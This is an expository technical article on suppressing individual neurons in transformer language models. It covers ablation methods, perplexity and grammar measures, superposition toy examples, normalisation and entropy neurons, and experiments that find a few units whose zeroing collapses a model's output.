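# Side effects of suppressing individual neurons in language models

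## What it means to suppress a neuron, and how the damage is measured

Neuron suppression changes what a language model does without retraining it. A researcher looks for a small set of internal units that seem to drive some unwanted output, such as insults or false statements, and switches them off or turns them down while the model runs. This often makes the unwanted output rarer, but sometimes the model also makes grammatical errors, repeats itself, or complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse. The size of these side effects determines whether the method is usable for removing dangerous behaviour. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and alter, of up to about 70 billion parameters. Researchers mostly have to infer how far it applies to larger commercial systems.

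### How one neuron contributes to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has a vector at each token position called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. The stream starts as a vector representing the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary token by comparing the stream with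 a vector for that token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention layers move information from one position to another. The neurons sit in the other kind of layer, the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward layer), which handles each position separately. For each of its neurons the block takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, which gives the neuron's pre-activation, and passes it through a nonlinear function, which gives the activation. The activation then scales a fixed direction, the neuron's write vector, and the block adds up the results. Leaving out constant terms, the block's output for an input $x$ is

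$$y = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its write vector. The activation changes from token to token and the write vector does not. To suppress neuron $i$ is to interfere with one term of this sum.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what a single term does to the prediction. If $e_w$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $w$, then adding $a_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies the probability of $w$ by $\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, before the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. One neuron therefore nudges the whole vocabulary at once, some tokens up and others down. In GPT-2 they found a write vector whose most promoted tokens include "drinks", "coffee" and "tea", and another that promotes "which", "whose"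 and "whom". Nobody would expect much harm to grammar from losing the former. The latter looks like part of the machinery for relative clauses. (This covers only the direct route to the output. Later layers also compute on the altered stream, and the formula leaves their reaction out.)

The version of GPT-2 that they annotated has 12 MLP blocks of 3,072 neurons each, 36,864 in all, and a stream of 768 dimensions. Each block therefore has four neurons per stream dimension, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the typical ratio. Because a block has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, the neurons' write vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. In this setting, a network can use superposition, representing more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

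Newer families such as Meta's Llama complicate the activation. Their neurons are gated, and each has two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation as

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where Swish (or SiLU) is near zero for strongly negative inputs and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones. The second factor can take either sign. The same neuron can therefore add its write vector at one token and subtract it at another, and a researcher who switches it off because of what it adds also loses what it subtracts.

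Papers differ in what they count as a neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses the definition above and counts between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in models of roughly two to four billion parameters. The rates reported in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, several hundred times the number of hidden units in its MLP blocks. Suppressing five neurons may therefore be a very different intervention from one paper to another.

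### Ways of suppressing it

A transformer has no blank value for a component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that an ablation therefore has to replace what it removes with another value, and that the choice of value matters more than it may seem.

Suppose a neuron's activation is about 2 on ordinary text and rises to 8 just before an insult. The table shows how much of the write vector $v$ each intervention removes at each kind of token.

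| Intervention | Activation afterwards | Removed on ordinary text | Removed before an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2v | 8v |
| Mean replacement | the average, here about 2 | about 0 | about 6v |
| Damping by a factor of 0.5 | half its usual value | 1v | 4v |
| Clamping negative values | unchanged at these tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent edit that deletes v | unchanged, but writes nothing | 2v | 8v |

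Zero ablation is the most common method and the bluntest, because it removes the neuron's average contribution as well as the variation around that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this point about attention heads, and it applies equally to neurons. In the example, zero ablation removes a contribution that later layers have always received on ordinary tokens. Mean replacement removes only the variation, but the average depends on which reference text the researcher chooses. Some studies instead use resampling, which inserts the neuron's activation from another, randomly drawn input.

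All of these replace the neuron's activation with one that carries no information about the current input, which is how Li and Janson (2024) define total ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Damping does not meet this definition, because a damped neuron still responds to the text, only more weakly. It is gentler, but some of the unwanted behaviour may survive. A multiplier above 1 strengthens the neuron's response instead. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half by turning up just ten neurons.

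Clamping is more selective, because it changes a neuron only when its pre-activation is negative. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, replace the pre-activation $p$ with $\max(p, 0)$. This would have done nothing in older networks, whose activation function already mapped all negative inputs to zero. The smooth functions in current models give small nonzero outputs for negative inputs. Swish never falls below about −0.28, but a gated neuron multiplies that output by another factor, which can make the result large. Kong and colleagues clamp the gate's pre-activation, so whenever it is negative, the clamp sets the neuron's activation to zero, whether that activation was positive or negative.

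The interventions described so far happen while the model runs, so a researcher can apply them to only some prompts. A permanent edit changes the stored weights and applies to every input. Some edits, such as setting a neuron's write vector to zero, have exactly the same effect as zero ablation at every token. Others change what the neuron responds to, or change weights across many neurons at once, and no single activation setting reproduces them.

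### Perplexity

The usual measure of general damage is perplexity. The researcher runs the model over a text that people wrote, records the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. Lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens; a GPT-2 that had lost everything and spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary would score 50,257. Only comparisons on the same text and with the same tokens mean anything.

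The same rise in perplexity can reflect different kinds of damage, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If suppression raises perplexity from 10 to 20, the average loss rises by ln 20 − ln 10 = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). If the rise is the same for every token, each correct token has half its former probability, and the model might still write passable prose. Perplexity would also reach 20 if function words and punctuation made up 30 per cent of the tokens and the whole rise fell on them. The loss on each of those tokens would then rise by 0.69 / 0.30, or about 2.3 nats, which cuts the probability of the right "the", "of" or comma to a tenth of what it was. That model would probably write badly broken English.

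The 30 per cent is assumed for the arithmetic, but such concentration is plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kong and colleagues compared one such intervention with a control that had the same perplexity, and traced the extra loss to determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles. Catastrophic rises in perplexity are only practical to report as logarithms. Qin and colleagues use the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the new perplexity and the old, so a score of 1 is a tenfold rise.

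### Grammar, fluency and tasks

To test grammar separately, linguists use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one point, where only one is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 English pairs from templates, a set later called TSE. Some pairs test subject-verb agreement, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles" against "The farmer near the parents smile", where the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. Others test reflexive pronouns ("The senators embarrassed themselves" against "herself"). The rest test words like "ever" that need a negative context ("No students have ever lived here" against "Most students have ever lived here").

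The other standard set, *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is broader. It has 67 collections of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories that range from agreement to ellipsis and the placement of question words. The majority vote of 20 human raters matched the intended answer 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for individual raters and 81.5 per cent for GPT-2. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so a model that drops from 80 to 65 per cent has lost half of its margin over chance.

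Comparing pairs of sentences works better than using a probability threshold to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because probability also depends on what a sentence says. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The moons emerge", to which GPT-2 assigns a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Using pairs in which both sentences have the same message cancels most of this effect. Asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical works less well than comparing pairs, since the answer also depends on whether the model can handle the question, and suppression may have damaged that ability too.

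Minimal pairs also have limitations. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) found that targeted syntactic evaluation, which uses minimal pairs, overestimates how systematic a model's syntax is. Models inflect verbs correctly much more often when they already rate the verb as likely in that context. The score also depends only on which sentence in a pair is more probable, so it doesn't change if suppression makes both sentences a thousand times less probable.

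Fluency is a property of text that the model writes itself, and it is the least standardised of these measures. Researchers ask human raters or another language model to grade samples, compute the samples' perplexity under a second, undamaged model, or count repeated phrases. Repetitive text can score well on perplexity under the second model, because a sentence repeated twenty times is very easy to predict. A damaged model's mistakes can also pile up during generation, because it continues from its own text, whereas in the perplexity test it always continues from correct human text.

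Researchers usually measure task accuracy with multiple-choice questions on science, common sense or reading. As with minimal pairs, the score depends only on how the model ranks a few options, so damage that lowers the probability of every option equally doesn't change it.

In practice, models with similar perplexity can differ widely in grammatical accuracy. Marvin and Linzen cite an early comparison in which an attention-based model had slightly better perplexity than an older recurrent network but made three times as many errors on hard agreement cases. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, so they have little effect on average perplexity. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) reported a substantial dissociation between perplexity and grammar scores across 34 test suites, and *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021)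 found large differences in syntactic performance between models with very similar perplexity. Those studies compared separately trained models. Kong and colleagues later produced the same kind of dissociation within single models by suppressing different neurons that raised perplexity by equal amounts.

### When the target and the language degrade together

A researcher might zero 200 neurons and find that toxic output falls by half, but that the model also starts leaving out articles such as "a" and "the". This result has at least three possible explanations, which have different consequences for safety work.

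The neurons may serve both functions, which is called entanglement. If entanglement fully explains the damage, suppressing those neurons, however carefully, cannot remove one function and spare the other. That would require intervening on something other than whole neurons.

Alternatively, the researcher may have chosen the wrong neurons. Perhaps 20 of the 200 drive the toxic output, while others handle grammar and were included because they are active in nearly every sentence, including toxic ones. When Li and Subramani ranked neurons for the same tasks with two automated methods, the resulting sets had an average overlap of 0.16 (the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either). For sets of equal size, that means they shared little more than a quarter of their members. With one of the methods, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of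 only 3.9 per cent of those that mattered for any single example. A fixed list of "the neurons for X" may therefore match individual examples poorly. Better selection would remedy side effects of this sort, so they are not evidence of a limit in principle.

The intervention itself may also cause damage. Li and Janson distinguish two effects of overwriting an activation. Deletion is the loss of the information that the activation carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information. The new value may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one, or it may clash with the rest of the stream and put those layers in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the neuron did. There is evidence that spoofing can account for much of the damage under zero ablation, and a side effect that comes from spoofing might vanish if the same neurons were suppressed by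 mean replacement or damping.

All of these explanations can apply to the same experiment, to different degrees, and researchers need controls to tell them apart. The simplest control is to suppress the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. This is a weak test because random neurons often do so little that almost any deliberately chosen set looks special by comparison. A stricter control is to suppress enough other neurons to reach the same perplexity, then check whether grammar or task accuracy suffers as much. Even this control can mislead, because setting a neuron with a large average activation to zero causes a large disruption. The targeted neurons can therefore harm grammar more than the control set when suppressed, even if they have no special role in grammar.

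## Why one neuron can serve several functions

The main theory of why one neuron in a language model can serve several functions is that networks represent far more features than they have neurons, so most neurons help represent several features. The theory makes fairly specific predictions about what breaks when a researcher switches a neuron off, and small cases are simple enough to work out by hand.

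### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is Python code" or "the subject is plural". They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activations move further in that direction when the property holds more strongly. A 100-dimensional space can fit only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles.

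*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions by assigning the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, later layers also receive a faint signal for several others.

The simplest network in "Toy Models of Superposition" receives a list of artificial features, compresses it into fewer numbers and has to reconstruct the list. The last step of the reconstruction turns negative results into zero. When the network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of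 the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Rare features can share dimensions with little interference because they are seldom active together. The last step of the reconstruction also helps by setting the small negative values that interference produces to zero. A purely linear network, which lacks this step, never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

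Language seems to suit this strategy because much of what a model learns comes up rarely in text. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

### Three features on two neurons

Suppose two neurons represent three features, each as a vector of length 1, at 90, 210 and 330 degrees. (The toy networks favour this triangle when the three are equally important and equally rare.) With the horizontal neuron's activation written first, the vectors are

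$$f_1 = (0,\ 1), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The example allows negative activations, which gated neurons also have. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's vector and treating negative results as zero. If only feature 2 is active, the three dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the readings are 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. If features 2 and 3 are active together, each reads as 0.5, half its true value.

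Zeroing the vertical neuron erases feature 1 and removes a quarter of the squared length of features 2 and 3. Zeroing the horizontal neuron leaves feature 1 unchanged but removes three quarters of the squared length of the other two. The table gives the readings of all three features when only one is active.

| Active feature | Both neurons intact | Vertical neuron zeroed | Horizontal neuron zeroed |
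|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

If feature 1 stands for insults, a researcher can remove it completely by zeroing the vertical neuron, which only weakens the other two features. If feature 2 stands for insults instead, zeroing a single neuron can't remove it completely. Zeroing the horizontal neuron comes closest, but it leaves features 2 and 3 with identical activations, so the network can no longer distinguish them and falsely detects feature 3 whenever feature 2 is active.

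Removing a direction instead of a whole neuron would help only partly. Removing the 210-degree direction deletes feature 2, but also takes away a quarter of the squared length of each of the other features. In this arrangement, removing any one direction causes a total loss of 1.5 times the squared length of a single feature.

Elhage and colleagues also trained versions in which the hidden units are neurons, each with its own nonlinear activation. In a model with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active 4 per cent of the time or less, each feature was represented by a pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, one for each feature, so each neuron helped represent four features. Zeroing any one neuron would have damaged those four features without completely removing any of them.

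In a version of these networks that computed absolute values, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with smaller ones. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from the primary feature. Researchers who label neurons by the examples that activate them most will therefore tend to miss the secondary features, which suppression also damages. The networks also tended to use opposite directions for features that never occur together, and perpendicular directions for features that usually occur together. If language models do the same, the features that share neurons with insults mostly don't appear in insulting text, so a test on insulting prompts won't reveal the damage to them.

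Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of this generalises to real networks, though they are more confident that superposition occurs there than that it has the same geometry.

### Shared neurons without superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers ran experiments to test whether the neuron detects something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, which should also make it respond to snakes and ferrets. They found that it responded only to cats and cars.

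The same article attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition. The two are different, although many researchers talk as if they were the same. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, because there are more features than neurons to hold them. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons might represent two features, with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Each neuron responds to both features, and zeroing either neuron removes half the squared length of each feature. Yet there is no superposition, because there are no more features than dimensions and the features are at right angles. Removing the 45-degree direction, rather than a neuron, deletes one feature and leaves the other untouched.

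If language models merely store features at an angle to the neurons, side effects would come from working with the wrong units, and the right change of coordinates would remove them, but if the models store features in superposition, some side effects would remain in any coordinates.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Some neurons still represented several features, because the random starting weights happened to combine those features and training never separated them. Showing that a neuron responds to several features is therefore not enough to establish superposition.

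Some of the apparent sharing may also be an artefact of measurement. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, considered neurons that are active both when "bank" means a lender and when it means the side of a river. Standard measures count this as two unrelated concepts in one neuron, but the neuron may just be responding to the word. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. Suppressing a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would still affect both meanings, but the neuron would have only one function, so counting it as shared overstates how entangled the model is.

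### Two effects in one write vector

The triangle concerns the features that a neuron represents. Even a neuron that responds to only one thing can have several functions because of what it adds to the residual stream.

Suppose the neuron's write vector is

$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,g$$

where $u$ is a direction that makes the unwanted output more likely, $g$ is a direction that later layers use for grammar, and the two are unit vectors at right angles. Its activation is 5 in contexts that lead to the unwanted output and averages 1 elsewhere. Zero ablation in an unwanted context removes $5v$, or 4 units along $u$ and 3 along $g$. The table compares this with mean replacement at 1, and with a version of mean replacement that changes only the part of the contribution along $u$ and leaves the grammar part at its normal value.

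| Intervention | Lost in unwanted contexts | Lost elsewhere, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 4.0 of u, 3.0 of g | 0.8 of u, 0.6 of g |
| Mean replacement at 1 | 3.2 of u, 2.4 of g | 0 |
| Mean replacement that keeps the grammar part | 3.2 of u, 0 of g | 0 |

Any intervention that only changes the activation reduces the neuron's contributions to grammar and unwanted output in the same ratio, 3 to 4. Damping makes both losses smaller but keeps that ratio. The choice of intervention does affect where the grammar loss occurs. If one token in 100 comes from an unwanted context, zero ablation removes 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.624 units of grammar per token, about 95 per cent of it from ordinary text. Mean replacement removes 0.024 units, 26 times less, and in unwanted contexts it still removes 80 per cent as much of the unwanted contribution as zero ablation does.

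The zeros in the right-hand column are averages. If the activation on ordinary text alternates between 0 and 2, mean replacement at 1 adds 0.6 units of grammar at one token and removes 0.6 at the next, which could do harm even though the changes sum to zero. Keeping the grammar part avoids this, and researchers have tested a similar intervention in work on refusal, but the method requires knowing $g$ in advance. It also separates the grammar part from the unwanted output completely only because $u$ and $g$ are at right angles. Under superposition they might overlap, and then preserving everything along $g$ could also preserve some of the unwanted output.

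### Why effects do not add up

Because the residual stream is a sum, it would be natural to expect the damage from suppressing 200 neurons to equal the sum of the damage from suppressing each one. It generally doesn't, and one reason is normalisation. Before each attention layer and MLP block, and again before the final scoring step, the usual transformer rescales the stream to a standard size. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the stream's values and divides by their standard deviation:

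$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m(x)$ is the mean, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned adjustments. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so removing one contribution changes the size of all the others. Suppose, ignoring the mean and the adjustments, that a stream consists of two contributions at right angles with lengths 3 and 4. Its total length is 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher deletes the longer one, the shorter one goes from 0.6 to 1.0, although nobody touched the neuron that wrote it.

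Ignoring this can cause large errors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small with an estimate that holds the divisor fixed. On average, the estimate was off by 49 per cent of the size of the true effect. When they replaced the normalisation layers with fixed scaling and fine-tuned the model to work without them, the error fell to zero. A related shortcut, which estimates how a change at an earlier layer affects the output, was no more accurate without normalisation. Evidently, the other nonlinear parts of the network also prevent effects from simply adding up.

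Depth is another reason, because every later layer computes on the altered stream and adds its own altered output. As a hypothetical example, a small deviation would grow almost fivefold over 32 layers if each layer enlarged it by 5 per cent, but would shrink to about a fifth of its size if each layer reduced it by 5 per cent. Two suppressions that look equally small where they happen could therefore differ greatly in their effect on the output.

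There is evidence that the effects of ablation can shrink as well as grow. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that ablating a layer typically affected only a few of the layers after it, which suggests that damage does not always spread. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the compensation to normalisation. Ablating an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, could reduce the divisor used in the final normalisation, which enlarged everything that remained. Even a 2 per cent change in scale was enough to offset some of the damage.

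These experiments ablated attention layers and heads, but if neurons compensate for each other in the same way, tests of single neurons will be misleading. If two neurons can each perform the other's function, suppressing either one alone will seem harmless, and the damage will appear only when both are suppressed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything gets repaired. They treat an intervention as a dose $\lambda$ and argue that a later component responds linearly to it, with a slope that exists before any ablation. On this account, some components always counteract others, and when a researcher removes what they counteract, they stop, which looks like a repair. A straight line fitted 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined, in four models, on a task about factual verdicts. If this holds more widely, researchers could use those components'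 response to slight damping to predict their response to stronger damping before applying it. This would not by itself show how several suppressions combine.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a group in the last MLP block that earlier work had named entropy neurons. Entropy here measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These neurons have unusually long write vectors, but these point in directions that contribute almost nothing to the token scores in the final scoring step. GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream has about a dozen such directions.

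An active entropy neuron therefore adds length to the stream without favouring any token. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor and makes the probabilities more even. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 4 and 0, the model gives the first a probability of 98 per cent. If the neuron halves the scores to 2 and 0, that probability falls to 88 per cent, but the ranking stays the same.

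To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its mean activation and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with the normalisation divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases holding the divisor fixed removed most of the effect. Normalisation accounted for around 80 per cent of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

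The neurons seem to act as a hedge. One of them in GPT-2 Small slightly worsens the model's correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its activation rises when a passage repeats and the model can predict the next token with high confidence. When the researchers kept the activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent.

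A researcher could easily switch off such a neuron and conclude that doing so is harmless. The formula for a neuron's direct effect on token probabilities gives almost no change for any token. Minimal pairs and multiple-choice tests would also mostly miss the damage, because the ranking of tokens rarely changes. Perplexity would show the damage, mainly at tokens where the model is confident and wrong.

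Baroni and colleagues confirmed the role of normalisation in a different way. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its mean raised the loss. Fixing the same neurons in a version without normalisation had no effect. However, fine-tuning that left normalisation in place also weakened these neurons, so normalisation may not be the full explanation. The model without normalisation was overconfident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, but its loss was only slightly higher, so GPT-2 can evidently do without both normalisation and these neurons.

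Even entropy neurons appear to have a further function, which is to weakly restrain the model from copying claims in its prompt. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict what they know, such as a statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and asked them to complete the same sentence again. They then fixed the entropy neurons, 12 of them in Phi-1.5, at their average activation. In Phi-1.5, 2.5 per cent of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge switched to the claim in the prompt, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. The figure for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B was 6.2 per cent. Of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, only 0.4 per cent switched in Phi-1.5, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons. The entropy neurons stood out less from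 the random sets in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

Most of this work used base models, which have only learned to predict text. The findings probably apply to chat models as well, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after the further training that turns a base model into a chat model.

### Why grammar may be especially exposed

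Grammar should, in principle, suffer more from side effects than most other functions, because a model uses agreement, articles and punctuation in nearly every sentence but uses its Python features only when dealing with Python. Suppose a suppression weakens two features equally, one used at every second token and the other at one token in 10,000. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the damage affects 50,000 tokens for the common feature and ten for the rare one.

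This argument is not an experimental result, and the theory of superposition partly contradicts it. It assumes that suppressing a neuron typically weakens common and rare features equally, which would not happen in the toy networks. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features more frequent, the other four moved away, leaving it more room. The neurons that held the most important features also tended to hold nothing else. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also found that more frequent features tend to be better represented in toy models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Grammar is among the most frequent features of language, so training might well have protected it.

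The two views make different predictions. If grammar is vulnerable, suppressing neurons chosen for an unrelated behaviour should often damage it, and by more than a matched control does. Finding that such suppressions usually leave minimal-pair accuracy intact while damaging rare knowledge would be evidence against the argument. Perplexity on ordinary text cannot distinguish the two views, because common features dominate the average even when each is only slightly weakened. A fair test has to compare how much each function degrades on text that requires it.

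Evidence that grammar depends on a small set of neurons that do little else would also count against the argument. The selective damage to grammar that Kong and colleagues found came from a small group known as Wasserstein neurons. This is some evidence that grammar is concentrated, but it doesn't show that those neurons do nothing else. If grammar is concentrated in this way, most suppressions would spare it, and the few that hit those neurons would do severe damage.

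## Searches for the few units whose loss destroys all language

Some language models cannot write coherent text without a few of their units. The evidence mostly suggests that these units keep the rest of the network working, whatever the text is about, rather than storing the model's grammar.

### Masking units until perplexity rises tenfold

Qin and colleagues search for such units in two stages. They first give the model a short text, add random noise to the vectors that represent its tokens, and record how much each unit's output changes. The importance of unit $s$ is its average change over 100 rounds of noise:

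$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} \left| A_s(x) - A_s(x + 5\epsilon_k) \right|$$

where $A_s$ is the unit's output, $x$ is the input and $\epsilon_k$ is standard Gaussian noise. They then set the top-ranked unit to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stop when perplexity reaches ten times its original value.

All 21 models tested, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, crossed this threshold when 45 or fewer units were suppressed. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for eight of them.

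| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-Instruct | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
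| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, the figure given in the abstract. It rose by a little over three orders of magnitude in the 72-billion-parameter model, which the abstract mentions in the same sentence as that figure.

The damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a perplexity more than ten times what it would get by guessing evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so it must be confidently predicting wrong tokens. Above the level of even guessing, a higher perplexity reflects more misplaced confidence and indicates little about how much language the model has lost.

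With seven units zeroed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "What is the capital of France?" with a row of backslashes. It and two other models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks tested. Guessing would normally score above zero on one of these, the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, but the scoring accepts only answers in one exact format. The models may or may not have lost their knowledge of the subjects, since they could no longer write an answer.

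Not every model collapsed. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zeroing 45 units raised perplexity about fourteenfold, and zeroing as many as 1,000 raised it less than a hundredfold.

### The last unit

When collapse happens, it can be very sudden. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units. Perplexity was 17.9 with no units zeroed, at most 18.5 with any one zeroed, at most 24.9 with any three zeroed, and 1.59 million with all four zeroed. The 3-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, with a perplexity of at most 30.2 with any three units zeroed and about 387,000 with all four zeroed.

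Some jump at the last unit is inevitable, because the search stops at whichever unit crosses the threshold. But the threshold is only tenfold, so the procedure doesn't explain a jump from 25 to over a million. Qin and colleagues suggest that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which the remaining units can partly compensate for missing ones. The subset results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which several units serve the same function and any one of them is enough.

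### What the search counts as a neuron

The rates that Qin and colleagues report imply far more units than the models have MLP neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they report four critical units at a rate of 6.43 in 100 million, which implies a total of about 62 million units. The model has only 131,072 MLP neurons, and fewer than 400,000 units per token even if every output of every weight matrix in its layers counts. The total probably counts the same units again at each token of some text. On the more natural count, which includes each of these outputs once, about one unit in 94,000 is critical. That share is still very small, but it is more than a hundred times the reported one.

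Most of the critical units are outputs of an MLP block's last weight matrix, down_proj, rather than neurons in the usual sense of the block's hidden units. Each column of down_proj is one neuron's write vector, and each output is one component of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Zeroing an output therefore leaves all 8,192 neurons in the block active but removes one component of what each of them writes.

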